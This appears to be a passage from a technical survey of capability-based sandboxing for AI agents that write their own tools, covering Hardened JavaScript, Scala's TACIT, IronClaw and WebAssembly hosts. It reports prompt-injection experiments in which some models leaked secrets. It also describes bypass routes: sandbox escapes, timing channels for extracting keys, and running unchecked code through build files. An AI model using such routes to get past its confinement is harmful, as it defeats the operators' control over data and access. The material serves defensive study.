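Calling `lockdown` freezes the built-in objects that all programs share. A tool that then tries to replace `push` gets an error. As Endo's *SES* documentation explains, `lockdown` also alters a few built-ins that expose too much, such as text-comparison functions that reveal the host's language settings. It leaves `fetch` and other powerful functions available to the main program.

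The compartment keeps those functions away from the tool. A compartment is an environment with its own global names. It shares the frozen built-ins, so a program in one compartment can recognise a list from another, but it starts without network or file access. It also lacks the current time and `Math.random`. The random-number generator's internal state changes with each call, so two programs that share a generator can use it to signal to each other.

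JavaScript has several functions that turn text into running code, and each compartment gets its own versions. Code that the summary tool creates with them can use only the names in that compartment, so the tool can write and run the counter from the earlier example without gaining access to anything new. When a function passes from one compartment to another, the constructor that all functions inherit could otherwise give the recipient access to the function's original global names. SES replaces that constructor during lockdown with one that only throws errors.

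The tool receives only `reports` and `post`. `harden` freezes each object and everything reachable from it through properties and inheritance, so one tool cannot replace `post.send` with a version that copies other tools' messages. It does not freeze variables inside functions, so the count in `atMost` still rises as intended.

According to Endo, if SES and everything beneath it are correct, code in a compartment with no endowments starts with access to only one changeable object, its own set of global names. It cannot read files, use the network or measure time, but it can still run forever and use any amount of memory. In JavaScriptCore, Safari's engine, it may also be able to see the chain of function calls that led to it, which can include the location of files on the host's disk.

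Once the host passes in objects, it has to maintain these limits itself. Giving two tools the same `Map`, a standard table of keys and values, lets them exchange references, because a `Map` remains changeable even after hardening. The `atMost` wrapper counts each message before sending it. Otherwise, a tool could exceed the limit by passing in an object that calls `send` again while the mail sender is converting it to text. Endo's more general advice is to handle a tool's objects through promises, which postpone the interaction until the current operation has finished.

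The enforcement layer is large, and includes the JavaScript engine, the operating system, any attached debugger, and all code that ran in the same environment before `lockdown`. A compromised library that loads before `lockdown` can undermine everything that runs afterwards. Endo reports that three engineers spent four weeks assessing SES in June 2021 and found no unknown vulnerabilities, though the assessment led to one change for a known problem. A joint bug hunt with MetaMask the next month found no critical flaws. These results are encouraging, but they are five years old and do not cover the JavaScript engines.

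SEARL and many other tool-making agents write Python, so their developers would have to switch languages or put the boundary outside the language. For those who switch to JavaScript, most existing code runs under lockdown without changes, according to the Endo project. The usual exception is code that tries to override a property inherited from a frozen built-in, and a small edit normally fixes it.

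### Taming existing libraries

The objects a host passes to a tool usually come from libraries written without capabilities in mind. Taming such a library means reviewing it and exposing only the parts that give their holder no more access than it should have.

Joe-E removes individual constructors and methods from Java's `File` class. One constructor takes a path and returns an object for that file, so Joe-E removes it to stop code from using it to reach the whole disk. Joe-E also removes the method `getParentFile`. A `File` object for a folder should give access to only that folder and its contents, but `getParentFile` returns the folder above, so code could call it repeatedly to reach the top of the file system.

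Another constructor takes a folder and the name of something inside it, which is what a program needs to pass on part of its access. But if the folder is `null`, Java's value for "no object", the constructor treats the name as a full path and can again reach any file. Joe-E's library therefore supplies a replacement that first checks that the folder is not `null`. The replacement is written in unrestricted Java, so it belongs to the enforcement layer.

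Such details are easy to miss. Mettler and colleagues report that a security review of the DarpaBrowser found several methods on E's list of tamed methods that should have been excluded. They checked each Java method before allowing it and still considered taming "a substantial weakness in our approach". Taming is also slow, which limits how many libraries people tame.

For self-written tools, the amount of work depends on what their libraries do. A library that only computes, such as a date parser, can run inside a compartment with no endowments. Only libraries that use resources outside the compartment need taming or a purpose-built wrapper. LavaMoat, a tool that works with Endo, helps with the large number of libraries that expect network or file access. According to Endo, it generates a policy listing the capabilities each library appears to need, which people can review before it takes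 effect. This review is essential because a malicious library that uses the network will appear to need network access.

### Named capabilities for agents

Endo also includes the Pet Dæmon, which lets ordinary users handle capabilities. They can give objects they hold "pet names", such as "quarterly reports", and send the objects to others. A pet name is only a label in the user's own list, so an agent that learns the name without receiving the object can't use the object. On an ordinary computer, a program can often open a file if it knows the file's name.

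Endo's daemon runs in the background and manages guest programs in separate worker processes, each using Hardened JavaScript. Guests and the user have different interfaces to the daemon. When a guest makes a request, it goes to the user's side for an answer, according to the daemon's package page.

Endo Familiar, a prototype from 2026, applies this approach to AI agents. The agent receives named capabilities from a user's inventory. Text planted in a web page may cause the model to try to send mail, but the attempt fails if the user has not given the agent a mail sender. An agent that has a mail sender can still misuse it.

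Endo's developers have also planned an agent that handles model-written code this way. In kriskowal's issue *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, the agent is a plugin without its own user interface. It has storage for pet names, a way to exchange messages with the user, and one worker process. It can also ask for capabilities and save those it receives. The plugin has to request even the network address and credential it needs to connect to the language model. When the model writes code, the plugin turns the code into a request for evaluation, which the user sees.

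Code approved under Endo's rules can use only the objects it receives, whereas a command approved in an ordinary coding agent runs with all the authority of the user's account. If the request also lists those objects by their pet names, a user who cannot read JavaScript could at least see that the code would get only "quarterly reports". A user who approves every request without looking loses most of this benefit.

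### What researchers have proved

The previous section argued that new tools cannot extend an agent's reach, assuming that the language follows the capability rules. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly stated precisely what this requires and proved that a simplified version of Caja meets those requirements.

They represent a program's authority as an upper bound on the memory locations it may read or write. Suppose a program t runs to completion while another program, u, waits. They call a language "authority safe" if it satisfies two conditions. If t wrote nothing that falls within what u may read, then u's authority stays the same. If t did write something there, u's authority may grow, but only within a limit:

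authority of u afterwards ⊆ authority of u before ∪ authority of t before ∪ access to newly created objects.

The program u can thus gain only what t could already do or access to something new. Maffeis and colleagues proved that every capability-safe language, as they define it, is authority safe. They also proved that authority safety isolates programs that run one after another if, at the start, no program has the authority to write something that a later program may read or to perform a forbidden action. The programs then cannot interfere with each other or perform a forbidden action.

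They then showed that the core of Cajita, the strict language inside Caja, is capability safe. Caja had no formal specification, so they reconstructed the rules from its published code and left out features they considered inessential. They also assumed that the two functions Cajita programs use to read and write properties never return certain dangerous built-ins. Their result therefore applies to the design, and a mistake in Google's implementation could still let code escape. It also covers only programs that run in sequence, under an older version of JavaScript.

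Wrappers need a different kind of proof, because a sound language does not prevent someone from writing a bad wrapper. *Reasoning about External Calls* (2025) notes more generally that object capabilities make secure programs possible but cannot guarantee that any particular program is secure. In *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, Stefan and Mitchell examined several standard patterns using a program that searches through a model's possible states. The program found known vulnerabilities that earlier studies had left unrepaired, and the two proposed new versions that passed the same analysis.

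Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, proved properties of wrappers that hold whatever the code on the other side does. Their central idea is a "low-integrity" value, roughly one from which no code can extract a direct reference to private state. A number is always low-integrity. A function is low-integrity if calling it with low-integrity arguments can return only low-integrity results. For a read-only wrapper, this gives the rule:

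if reading the original always gives a low-integrity value, the wrapper is itself low-integrity.

The condition is the formal version of the previous section's warning about a `read` that returns file objects.

Swasey and colleagues' main theorem, "robust safety", concerns trusted code that contains assertions, statements that should always be true. In one example, trusted code creates a private memory cell containing 2, shares a read-only wrapper for it, and asserts that the cell still contains 2. If the trusted code provably shares only low-integrity values, no untrusted program can make the assertion fail. They also verified a revocable forwarder, a membrane, and the sealed boxes mentioned earlier, and checked all their results with the Coq proof assistant.

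The theorem suits an agent that writes its own tools because it covers arbitrary outside code. Someone has to verify the wrapper once, and the agent can then write any number of tools that use it. But the proofs apply to a small formal language with functions, mutable memory and concurrent threads. Applying them to a JavaScript mail wrapper would require showing that JavaScript and the wrapper behave as the formal model does. The proofs also cover only invariants, such as the contents of the cell, and not secrets leaking through timing.

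### How language-level sandboxes have failed

A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside can affect. Some language-level sandboxes, like Joe-E and Hardened JavaScript, apply capability rules from the start. Others filter code written in an ordinary language, rejecting or rewriting code that uses features known to be dangerous. A filter's designers have to anticipate every route to something powerful, and JavaScript has many such routes.

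Maffeis and colleagues examined two filters that large websites used around 2010. Yahoo's ADsafe restricted the scripts in advertisements, and the researchers found three ways for an advertisement to escape it. Facebook's FBJS restricted the scripts in third-party applications. Two applications could exchange data through a shared built-in object without going through Facebook's software, and a related flaw let an application break out of the sandbox entirely. ADsafe's developer fixed the flaws promptly, and Facebook was working on a repair when the paper appeared.

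FBJS failed because programs could still change shared built-in functions, which `lockdown` now prevents. The ADsafe flaws were in library functions that Yahoo supplied to the advertisements. They resemble taming mistakes, which capability rules do not prevent. E's list of tamed methods contained such mistakes, and Joe-E's library needed correcting because it did not check file names properly, which broke the isolation between parts of the file system.

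Filtering can also work when someone proves that the filter is complete. Maffeis and colleagues designed a filtered version of JavaScript that was not based on capabilities but allowed more of the language than Cajita did, and they proved it authority safe. The proof depended on a precise description of everything JavaScript could do at the time, so someone would have to recheck the proof whenever the language gained a feature.

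Both kinds of sandbox have therefore failed in the code that connects untrusted programs to the outside, and the cases are too few and too old to give a failure rate for either. Capability rules still make a review easier. A reviewer of the summary tool's compartment can start from two objects, `reports` and `post`, and follow what each one leads to, whereas a reviewer of a filter has to consider the entire language. Neither kind of sandbox helps if the JavaScript engine has a memory error, because code that can overwrite memory no longer needs a reference to reach an object. Endo therefore recommends combining SES with coarser boundaries such as separate processes.

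## Checking a tool's capabilities before it runs

In Hardened JavaScript, a summary tool that tries to use a fetcher it does not hold fails only when that line runs, perhaps after the tool has already sent a message. A compiler can catch the mistake before the tool starts if the code's types record which capabilities it holds. A type is a description, such as "text" or "whole number", that the compiler attaches to each value and uses to reject code that uses the wrong kind of value. Capture checking, an experimental extension to the programming language Scala 3, adds capabilities to these descriptions.

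In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this extension to build TACIT, which restricts what AI agents can do. An agent connected to TACIT writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools one by one, and TACIT runs only the programs that compile under its rules.

### Capabilities in types

Suppose `out` is a file that a program may write to. Here are two functions:

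```
val save: String ->{out} Unit = text => out.write(text)
val tidy: String -> String    = text => text.trim
```

The function `save` takes text and writes it to the file. `Unit` means it returns nothing useful. The braces on its arrow contain its capture set, which lists the capabilities the function may use. The function `tidy` removes spaces from both ends of a text. Its plain arrow means its capture set is empty, so `tidy` is a pure function, which can compute an answer from its input but cannot affect anything else. A double arrow, as in `String => String`, allows any capabilities.

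The compiler usually infers capture sets. If `tidy` also wrote its text to `out`, the compiler would infer the type `String ->{out} String` and reject the program, because that type does not fit the declared type `String -> String`. A pure function can always be used where a function that may use `out` is expected, because it does less than the type allows.

Objects have capture sets too. In Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview*, a logger that writes to `out` has the type `Logger^{out}`, and a function that uses the logger `lg` has `{lg}` on the arrow in its type. Capture sets correspond to the arrows in the weekly-summary graph, but the compiler derives them from the code before anything runs. They are only an upper bound on what the code uses, so the type of `save` would be the same if it wrote to the file only on some runs.

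Mutable variables also count as capabilities. A function that adds one to `counter` has `{counter}` in its type, so a pure function cannot store data in a variable for another function to read.

Capture sets also limit how long code can keep a capability. TACIT's `requestFileSystem` gives access to a folder for the length of one block of code. The following program, adapted from Odersky and colleagues, does not compile:

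```
val later = requestFileSystem("/reports") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("march.txt").read()
}
```

The block receives the folder as `fs` and returns a function of type `() ->{fs} String`, which would read the report after the block has ended. Since `fs` does not exist outside the block, no type outside can include it, and the compiler rejects the program. If the block read the report and returned the text, the program would compile, because text carries no capability. The compiler also rejects code that carries `fs` out in a list or stores it in an outside variable.

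This would have helped in the weekly-summary example, where the summary tool stored the fetcher for later runs. If the fetcher existed only inside a block, the tool could use it during that call but could not keep it. But the compiler cannot withdraw access while a block is running, so a user who may want to do that still needs a forwarder that can be switched off.

### Safe mode

Programs in ordinary Scala can get around these types. A cast tells the compiler to treat a value as having a different type, so a program could relabel `save` as pure. Reflection lets a running program look up functions by name, and the compiler cannot tell in advance which functions the program will find. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a restricted form of the language that forbids unchecked casts, reflection, and annotations that switch off checks.

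Safe mode also restricts calls to libraries. Code can call a global function only if the function's developers compiled it in safe mode or marked it `@assumeSafe`. The compiler accepts a marked function without proof, so the programmer who marks it takes responsibility for having checked it by other means. Scala's documentation gives the example of a mail function that shows the user each message and sends it only if the user agrees. The underlying mail library is not safe, but the agent can reach it only through this function. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala an introduction* explains that agents cannot use the mark in their own code, because a model could otherwise mark anything as safe.

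Safe mode can allow some powerful global names, whereas a Hardened JavaScript compartment starts without them. A function that uses the global `Console.out` has that name in its capture set, so it cannot be treated as pure. Developers therefore do not have to rewrite a program to pass every capability from its entry point to the function that needs it.

Exceptions are harder to track, because almost any code can fail by dividing by zero or running out of memory. Safe mode lets functions throw exceptions and relies on the calling program to catch them and turn them into ordinary values. As in Joe-E, an exception cannot contain a capability.

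Researchers have computer-checked proofs that the basic type system is sound. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a proof for an extension in which types can exclude whole kinds of capability. These proofs do not cover all of safe mode. Odersky and colleagues say a further proof would be needed to show that safe mode has the properties TACIT relies on.

### From snippet to result

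TACIT runs as an MCP server, so existing agents can connect to it without modification. Each request goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a snippet of Scala and sends it to the server in a tool call.
2. The server makes TACIT's library available to the snippet and passes it to the compiler.
3. If the compiler finds an error, nothing runs. The server returns the error message, and the model can correct the code.
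4. If the snippet compiles, a REPL, which is a program that runs code one piece at a time, executes it.
5. The snippet uses files, commands and the network through the library, and the server returns the printed output to the model.

The third step also prevents some code from failing partway through. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later system from the same research group, gives an example in which a model's snippet subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects the whole snippet, so the balance stays at 100. Python would have subtracted the 50 before the error occurred. This protects only against errors that a compiler can detect, so a snippet that compiles can still fail halfway through.

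Capture checking adds little delay to compilation. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that it took less than 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library.

The library performs checks that types cannot express. A capture set shows that a function uses a folder, but not which paths it will request, so the library checks each path at run time and refuses any outside the folder. Snippets similarly request commands and web hosts by listing the ones they need.

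The model writes those requests itself, so the operator, who sets up the server, has to set the real limit. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the project's documentation, describes the settings. By default, snippets can open only folders within the server's working directory. An operator can also list permitted commands and hosts, and a snippet can then use only those that appear on both its own list and the operator's. If the operator sets no list of hosts, a snippet can name any host. Operators should also disable the agent's built-in shell and file tools, since these bypass TACIT.

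According to lampepfl's *TACIT*, an earlier copy of the documentation from the research group's GitHub account, the server enforced safe mode's rules with a filter that searched snippets for forbidden text patterns. The later version keeps the filter and adds the compiler's own safe mode, which is the default in its list of options.

### Data the agent can process but not read

Some leaks consist entirely of permitted actions. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a folder of contracts, and its model runs on another company's computers. If a snippet prints a contract, the text goes to that company as part of the model's next input. A container would allow both steps because the agent needs to read files and contact its model.

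TACIT's library therefore puts the contents of secret files in a wrapper. The operator chooses which paths count as secret. Simplified, the wrapper looks like this:

```
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`T` stands for the type of the hidden data. The agent cannot take the data out. It can only give `map` a function, which `map` applies to the data before wrapping the result:

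```
val notes = readClassified("secret/notes.txt")
notes.map(text => text.length)      // compiles
notes.map(text => out.write(text))  // does not compile
```

The function has to be pure because it handles the unwrapped secret. If it held a file, a network connection or a variable that other code could read, it could copy the secret there, and wrapping the result would not protect it. The plain arrow in the definition of `map` rules out all of these, so nobody has to list the dangerous operations. Odersky and colleagues think capability systems that work only at run time cannot do this.

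A pure function can count words or search for a date, but summarising a contract usually takes a language model. TACIT can pass the wrapped text to a second model that the operator trusts, typically one running locally, and wrap its answer. The type system treats this call as pure, which is correct only if the model's service keeps nothing between requests. The operator has to ensure this. When the agent prints a wrapped value, it sees `Classified(****)`, while a separate output shows the user the actual text.

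The wrapper protects the secrecy of files but doesn't stop an agent from changing them. An agent can wrap any text and write it to a secret file, such as the one listing who may log in to the machine. Glama's copy of the documentation warns about this and describes a setting that prevents it, but the default allows such writes.

The later version of TACIT can also send wrapped data to a permitted web host, for example to log in to a service with a key the agent cannot read. Keeping secrets safe then depends partly on which hosts are permitted. If they include a site where anyone can publish text, a misled model could post a secret there and then download the public page as ordinary text.

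### Sessions and self-written functions

A snippet can run in a fresh REPL or in a named session, where functions and values remain available to later snippets. An agent could define this function in one turn:

```
def countMentions(fs: FileSystem^, client: String): Int = ...
```

In a later turn, the function is still there, but the folder access from the earlier turn has lapsed because its block has ended. The agent has to open the folder again and pass it in:

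```
requestFileSystem("/reports") { fs =>
  countMentions(fs, "Acme")
}
```

Wrapped data also persists between turns and stays wrapped. In an example from Odersky and colleagues, the agent summarises a secret contract in one turn and computes the summary's length in the next. The user sees the length, but the agent sees only asterisks.

A function written like `countMentions` has no lasting access of its own. But TACIT makes the capability to request access available throughout a session, so the agent could also write a function that calls `requestFileSystem` and opens the folder every time it runs. Only the operator's settings limit that function, and they are the same for every function in the session. To restrict one function further, the code that uses it has to require a narrower type. For example, `Classified.map` accepts only pure functions, so it would reject this one.

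Sessions are the closest TACIT comes to registered tools, but a session is not a registry that several agents can search, and TACIT keeps no separate grant for each function. The benchmark tasks that Odersky and colleagues used rely on functions the developers supplied in advance, so the results give no direct evidence of how well the limits would hold as an agent wrote and revised hundreds of its own.

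Zhao and colleagues take this somewhat further in LACUNA, treating an agent's skill library as the set of functions available at a given point in the program. The agent revises a skill by defining a new function with the same name and signature, and later calls use the new version. As the first section described, an approval tied to a tool's name can carry over to changed code. Types partly solve this problem. If the calling code requires a function with a particular capture set, the new version cannot use any capabilities outside that set. It can still use the same capabilities differently, for example by sending a different message through the same mail sender.

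When running code generated by the model requests more code, LACUNA also has the compiler check the new code as if it had been written at that point in the program, so it can use only what is available there. The LACUNA experiments do not track a skill library over time either. CapybaraClaw may provide a better test. *Making the AI agents safe with Scala*, from Scala Days, describes it as a project to build a permanently running agent on TACIT.

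### Testing for leaks

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a directory of secrets, including API keys and confidential documents. They gave agents 12 ordinary tasks, such as listing the functions a web application offers or summarising a secret incident report. They paired each task with 10 injections, for a total of 120 trials. Some injections were simple instructions hidden in code comments. Others imitated system messages, claimed that the secrets were only test data, or supplied ready-made Scala code that read the secret files.

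In 11 further trials, the user was the attacker. Five prompts asked for secrets directly, and six used a pretext, such as an administrator who urgently needed to replace passwords. The researchers ran all 131 trials with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with them in plain text. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

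| Model | Kind of trial | Leaks with wrapper | Leaks without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 with a malicious user | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 with a malicious user | 0 | 8 |

Without the wrapper, 98.5% of Sonnet's trials and 91.6% of MiniMax's had no leaks. These totals make the unprotected mode look safer than it was, because most trials used injections that both models usually resisted. When the user asked for the secrets, MiniMax revealed them in 8 of 11 trials.

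With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything, and both still completed most of the ordinary tasks. One agent tried to print a GitHub key from inside `map`, and another tried to write secret recommendations to a file. The compiler's type checks rejected both snippets because each contained a function that captured a capability.

The experiment is good evidence that TACIT works as designed against attempts to mislead the model. It is weaker evidence that TACIT withstands deliberate attacks on the enforcement layer, because the injections were written to persuade the model to reveal secrets, and only some supplied code. No attacker studied the compiler or the library for a flaw and adapted to what they found.

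### Testing on AgentDojo

The researchers also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. The benchmark covers banking, office work, Slack chat and travel booking. In the TACIT version, functions that read emails, files or reviews return wrapped data, so the model that writes the code never reads the attacker's text. If that model needs an address from an email, it can have a separate model extract it inside `map`.

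In 1,926 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, AgentDojo counted one successful attack. A user had asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different one in the hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but also quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo checks whether the output contains the attacker's text, so it counted the quotation as a success. Odersky and colleagues argue that this is a weakness of the scoring, since the rules allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user. This seems right, although the user still read the attacker's advertisement.

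The AgentDojo version may be a weaker test of purity than the leak experiment. Its instructions to the model include a warning that any side effects inside `map` happen immediately, which suggests the types did not track every function that sends or books something. If so, the low attack rate is due in large part to keeping the attacker's text away from the main model.

In LACUNA's own AgentDojo tests with the same two models, attackers succeeded in 8 of 1,898 trials, even though each agent had only the capabilities its task required. Zhao and colleagues consider these successes consistent with misuse of capabilities that the tasks needed.

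### What the compiler cannot check

Lampson's timing channel remains open, and Odersky and colleagues do not try to close it. A function inside `map` could run for several seconds only if a given bit of a key is one. By repeating this for each bit, an agent could in principle recover the whole key. TACIT's optional time limit could make the signal clearer, because the agent would see an error in one case and a normal result in the other.

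External commands are a larger gap. Scala's types don't constrain other programs that a snippet starts, and those programs run with the ambient authority of the server's account. Odersky and colleagues advise permitting only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. Their examples of safe commands include `sbt`, a tool for building Scala projects. But `sbt` runs code from the project's build files, so an agent that can edit those files could use it to run code that TACIT never checked.

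The guarantees also depend on library code that people have marked safe by hand. For example, a cache of a function's results changes a variable that the types do not track, so a reviewer has to confirm that it stores only those results and that the function always gives the same answer for the same input. If someone wrongly marked a function that writes to a log file as safe, an agent could call it inside `map` and leak a secret without a compiler error. The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines, which is manageable to review, but each new library adds more code to check. Odersky and colleagues note that formal proofs could replace some of this review, as the RustBelt project showed for similar code in Rust.

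Types also do not limit how much time or memory a tool uses. According to Glama's copy of the documentation, TACIT's time limit stops most waiting operations, but a function that only computes can continue in the background after the agent receives an error. Stopping it reliably requires running it in a separate process.

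## Giving each tool its own WebAssembly module or process

A WebAssembly runtime can stop a tool that computes forever, which TACIT's compiler cannot do. WebAssembly is an instruction format for an imaginary processor. Compilers for Rust, C, Go and other languages can produce it, and a runtime such as Wasmtime translates it for the real machine. Browser makers developed it to run untrusted code from websites at close to full speed.

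A module is one compiled unit of WebAssembly. When a runtime starts a module, it creates an instance with its own memory and confines the instance's reads and writes to that memory. A memory error in a tool written in C can therefore corrupt the tool's own data, but not the data of the host, the program running the module. WebAssembly also has no instruction for opening a file or using the network. An instance can only compute, use its memory, and call its own functions or those the host supplies. Without host functions, it can't reach anything outside itself, just as an object without references can't reach other objects.

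### The import list

A module has to list its imports, the functions it expects from the host. A WebAssembly component is a module packaged with a typed description of its interface. Here is a possible interface for the summary tool, in the notation that components use.

```
world summary-tool {
  import read-report: func(name: string) -> option<string>;
  import send-message: func(text: string) -> bool;
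  export run: func() -> string;
}
```

A reviewer can extract the module's list of imports from the compiled file without reading the rest of the code. The host decides what each import does, so `read-report` could read the real reports or a folder of test data. This matches Miller's safe loader, which takes code and a table of references.

A reviewer can learn more from the import list when the imports are narrower. WASI is a standard set of system functions for WebAssembly, and its *Security* page compares three versions. In P1, a module imports general functions such as `fd_read`, which reads from an open file identified by a number, its position in a table that the host fills, much like Dennis and Van Horn's C-list. A reviewer can therefore see that the module can read from whatever files it receives, but not which files those will be. In P2, files, the network, the clock and randomness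 are separate imports, so a reviewer can see when a component has no network access.

Code in a P2 component also has to pass a network handle to each function that opens a connection. P3 drops the handle, so once the host grants network access, any code in the component can connect. This is convenient, but it brings back some ambient authority. If the summary tool had network access, a date-parsing library inside it could use the network too, without the rest of the tool passing it a handle.

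### Fixed permissions

Many hosts depart further from object capabilities by attaching fixed permissions to each module. For example, IronClaw (2026), a personal assistant that can build its own tools, offers every tool the same few functions and looks up what the calling tool may do with them. In version 0.4.0, an early release, `workspace-read` takes a path and `http-request` takes a web address, both as text. The tool passes the name of a resource, as `cp` does, and the host checks whether to allow access.

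Tools can call each other through `tool-invoke`, which takes another tool's alias and some text, and returns text. Because text cannot carry a reference, the summary tool cannot give its counter a read-only view of one folder or a share of its own five-message limit. Someone has to set the counter's permissions separately.

This restriction prevents planted text from making the agent pass the fetcher to the summary tool in an ordinary call, as it could in the weekly-summary example. A reviewer who reads a tool's permissions therefore knows all of them until someone changes the file. The tool's authority can still be wider than its permissions. If the summary tool may call a fetcher tool, it can send parts of the reports to any site the fetcher may contact, which makes the fetcher a possible confused deputy.

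WebAssembly does not require hosts to work this way. In WASI P2, for instance, the network handle is a reference that code can pass along or withhold.

### One call in IronClaw

Suppose a tool lists the open issues of a software project on GitHub. IronClaw reads its permissions from a file stored next to the module, and a tool without such a file gets none. The next section covers who writes that file. This one allows GET requests, which ask for data, to `api.github.com` under the path `/repos/acme/`, and it names a GitHub token the tool may use. A call in version 0.24.0 then goes as follows:

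1. IronClaw creates a fresh instance from code that it compiled when it registered the tool. The counts of web requests and tool calls start at zero.
2. The tool calls `http-request` with a method, an address, headers and perhaps a body. It has no other way to use the network.
3. The host checks that the tool has web access at all, and then compares the address and method with the tool's allowlist.
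4. The host takes the token from its encrypted store and inserts it into the request. The token never enters the tool's memory.
5. The host scans the request for secrets before sending it, and scans the response before giving it to the tool.
6. The tool returns its answer as text, and IronClaw discards the instance.

In the third step, a check that looked only at the beginning of an address would approve `https://api.github.com@example.org/` as a GitHub address. It actually leads to example.org, because the part before the @ sign is a user name. IronClaw rejects addresses that contain user names, resolves path segments such as `..` that could lead out of the permitted path, and requires an encrypted connection by default.

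File access has a less cautious default. In IronClaw's code, a tool without permission to read the workspace can't read any of it, but a tool with permission and no list of allowed folders can read all of it.

The scan in the fifth step looks for secrets that reach the tool some other way, for example when a server repeats the token in an error message. It searches for known patterns, so it could miss a token that the server encoded or split in two.

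Discarding the instance enforces Lampson's rule against keeping data between calls. The tool also cannot save an index for later use, since the interface has no function for writing files. It could still store data on a website it is allowed to write to, or receive saved context from the host. The interface also leaves timing channels open, since every tool can read the clock without a grant.

In this version, IronClaw's containers, which ran larger jobs, handled credentials differently from its WebAssembly tools. Programs in a container encrypted their own web traffic, so a proxy outside could not insert a token into it. According to IronClaw's security reference, a job that needed a token fetched it from the host in readable form, and code in the container could then copy it. The WebAssembly tools didn't have this problem because the host made their requests for them.

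### Limits on memory and running time

By default, IronClaw 0.24.0 gives each call 10 MB of memory, 60 seconds and 10 million units of fuel. Each instruction the tool executes uses roughly one unit, and the runtime stops the tool when none is left. IronClaw also allows at most 50 web requests and 20 calls to other tools per run.

A fuel limit restricts how much a tool computes, while a time limit restricts how long it runs. A tool that waits for a slow website uses time but almost no fuel, while an endless loop runs out of fuel quickly. Fuel limits are also repeatable, because with the same input and the same replies from the host, a tool stops at the same instruction whether the machine is busy or idle. A time limit might stop it halfway through a series of changes on one day and let it finish on another.

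A modern processor runs ten million instructions in about a hundredth of a second, which is enough to rearrange a web response but not to analyse a large file. The limit did not last, and NEAR AI's notes for a later version, *ironclaw-v0.27.0*, mention removing a "stale" 10-million limit from users' settings.

Version 0.24.0 predates its successor, NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v0.25.0* (2026), which is dated 11 April 2026. NEAR AI has since rebuilt the program, so the individual checks and numbers above may no longer apply. NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v0.28.0* (2026), from May, lists a WebAssembly runtime for the new design, with web requests from WebAssembly tools and from MCP going through one shared exit. According to NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.0.0* (2026), the July release replaced the agent's runtime, its storage and the part that hosts extensions. NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.4.0* (2026), from August, adds a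 proxy for each user that keeps certain credentials away from the code inside the containers.

### A coding agent without a shell

The prototype coding agent `wasm_agent.py` runs all of its model's programs as WebAssembly. The model can read and edit files with ordinary tools, but it has no shell and cannot run Python. One tool compiles Rust into a module and another runs the module in Wasmtime. To print a value, test a function or time a loop, the model has to write a Rust program, compile it, run it and read the output. In one run it printed the first ten prime numbers this way, then added a line for their sum and compiled and ran the program again to check the edit.

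These programs can print text but cannot use the network. They can reach files only in folders that the model lists when it runs them. The log records this list with the call, so a reader can later tell which files a program could have changed. A shell's log records only the command, which may have started any number of other programs.

The default fuel limit is 20 billion units, 2,000 times IronClaw's, which is enough for substantial computation. The agent can also download the source code of Rust libraries and compile it with its own code. This works for small libraries, but not for those that need to run their own program during compilation.

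The model chooses the folders, which is the weak point. An injected instruction could cause it to include the user's home directory, and WebAssembly would then give the program access to it. Other software has to reject such requests, which is easy when the folders appear as a plain list.

The compiler's file access should be limited too. Rust's `include_str!` copies a named file into a program during compilation. If the compiler runs with the user's full access, the compiled program could contain a private key from a folder the program was never granted. The Rust compiler would then be a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

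### Wassette and Cloudflare's isolates

Wassette connects WebAssembly components to existing agents through MCP. An agent can fetch a component from an online registry and load it as a tool, and the component starts with no access to files or the network. In a demonstration in Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025), a user asks the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to summarise a blog post with a newly loaded fetch component. Copilot asks the user to let the component contact `opensource.microsoft.com`, and the component can download the page only after the user agrees. The user had already switched off Copilot's built-in web tools, which could have fetched the page without that restriction.

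The permissions can also come from a policy file. An example in Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* allows reading and writing in one folder, reading a single configuration file, and connecting to `api.openai.com`. Each component has its own permissions, so a formatter and a fetcher can have different ones even when the same agent uses both. But developers have to rewrite existing MCP servers as components, according to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

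Cloudflare, which runs programs for other companies on its network, uses isolates instead of WebAssembly modules for most code that models write. An isolate is a separate instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Varda, Pai and Gupta say in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes, whereas a container typically needs hundreds of each. An agent can therefore run every snippet in a new isolate and discard it afterwards.

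The main program passes in objects, here adapted to the weekly summary:

```
const worker = env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: "2026-03-01",
  mainModule: "summary.js",
  modules: { "summary.js": code },
  env: { REPORTS: reportsStub, POST: postStub },
  globalOutbound: null
});
```

A stub is an object that forwards each call to the real object outside the isolate. The summary tool can call `env.POST.send(...)` as if the mail sender were a local library, but it cannot see inside the mail sender. This interface is much closer to object capabilities than IronClaw's is. The main program can pass further stubs as arguments, and a call can return a new object, such as one that ends a subscription. Developers can write `readOnly` and `atMost` wrappers in ordinary code and pass those in. A developer has to remember to block internet access separately, using the `null` in the last line.

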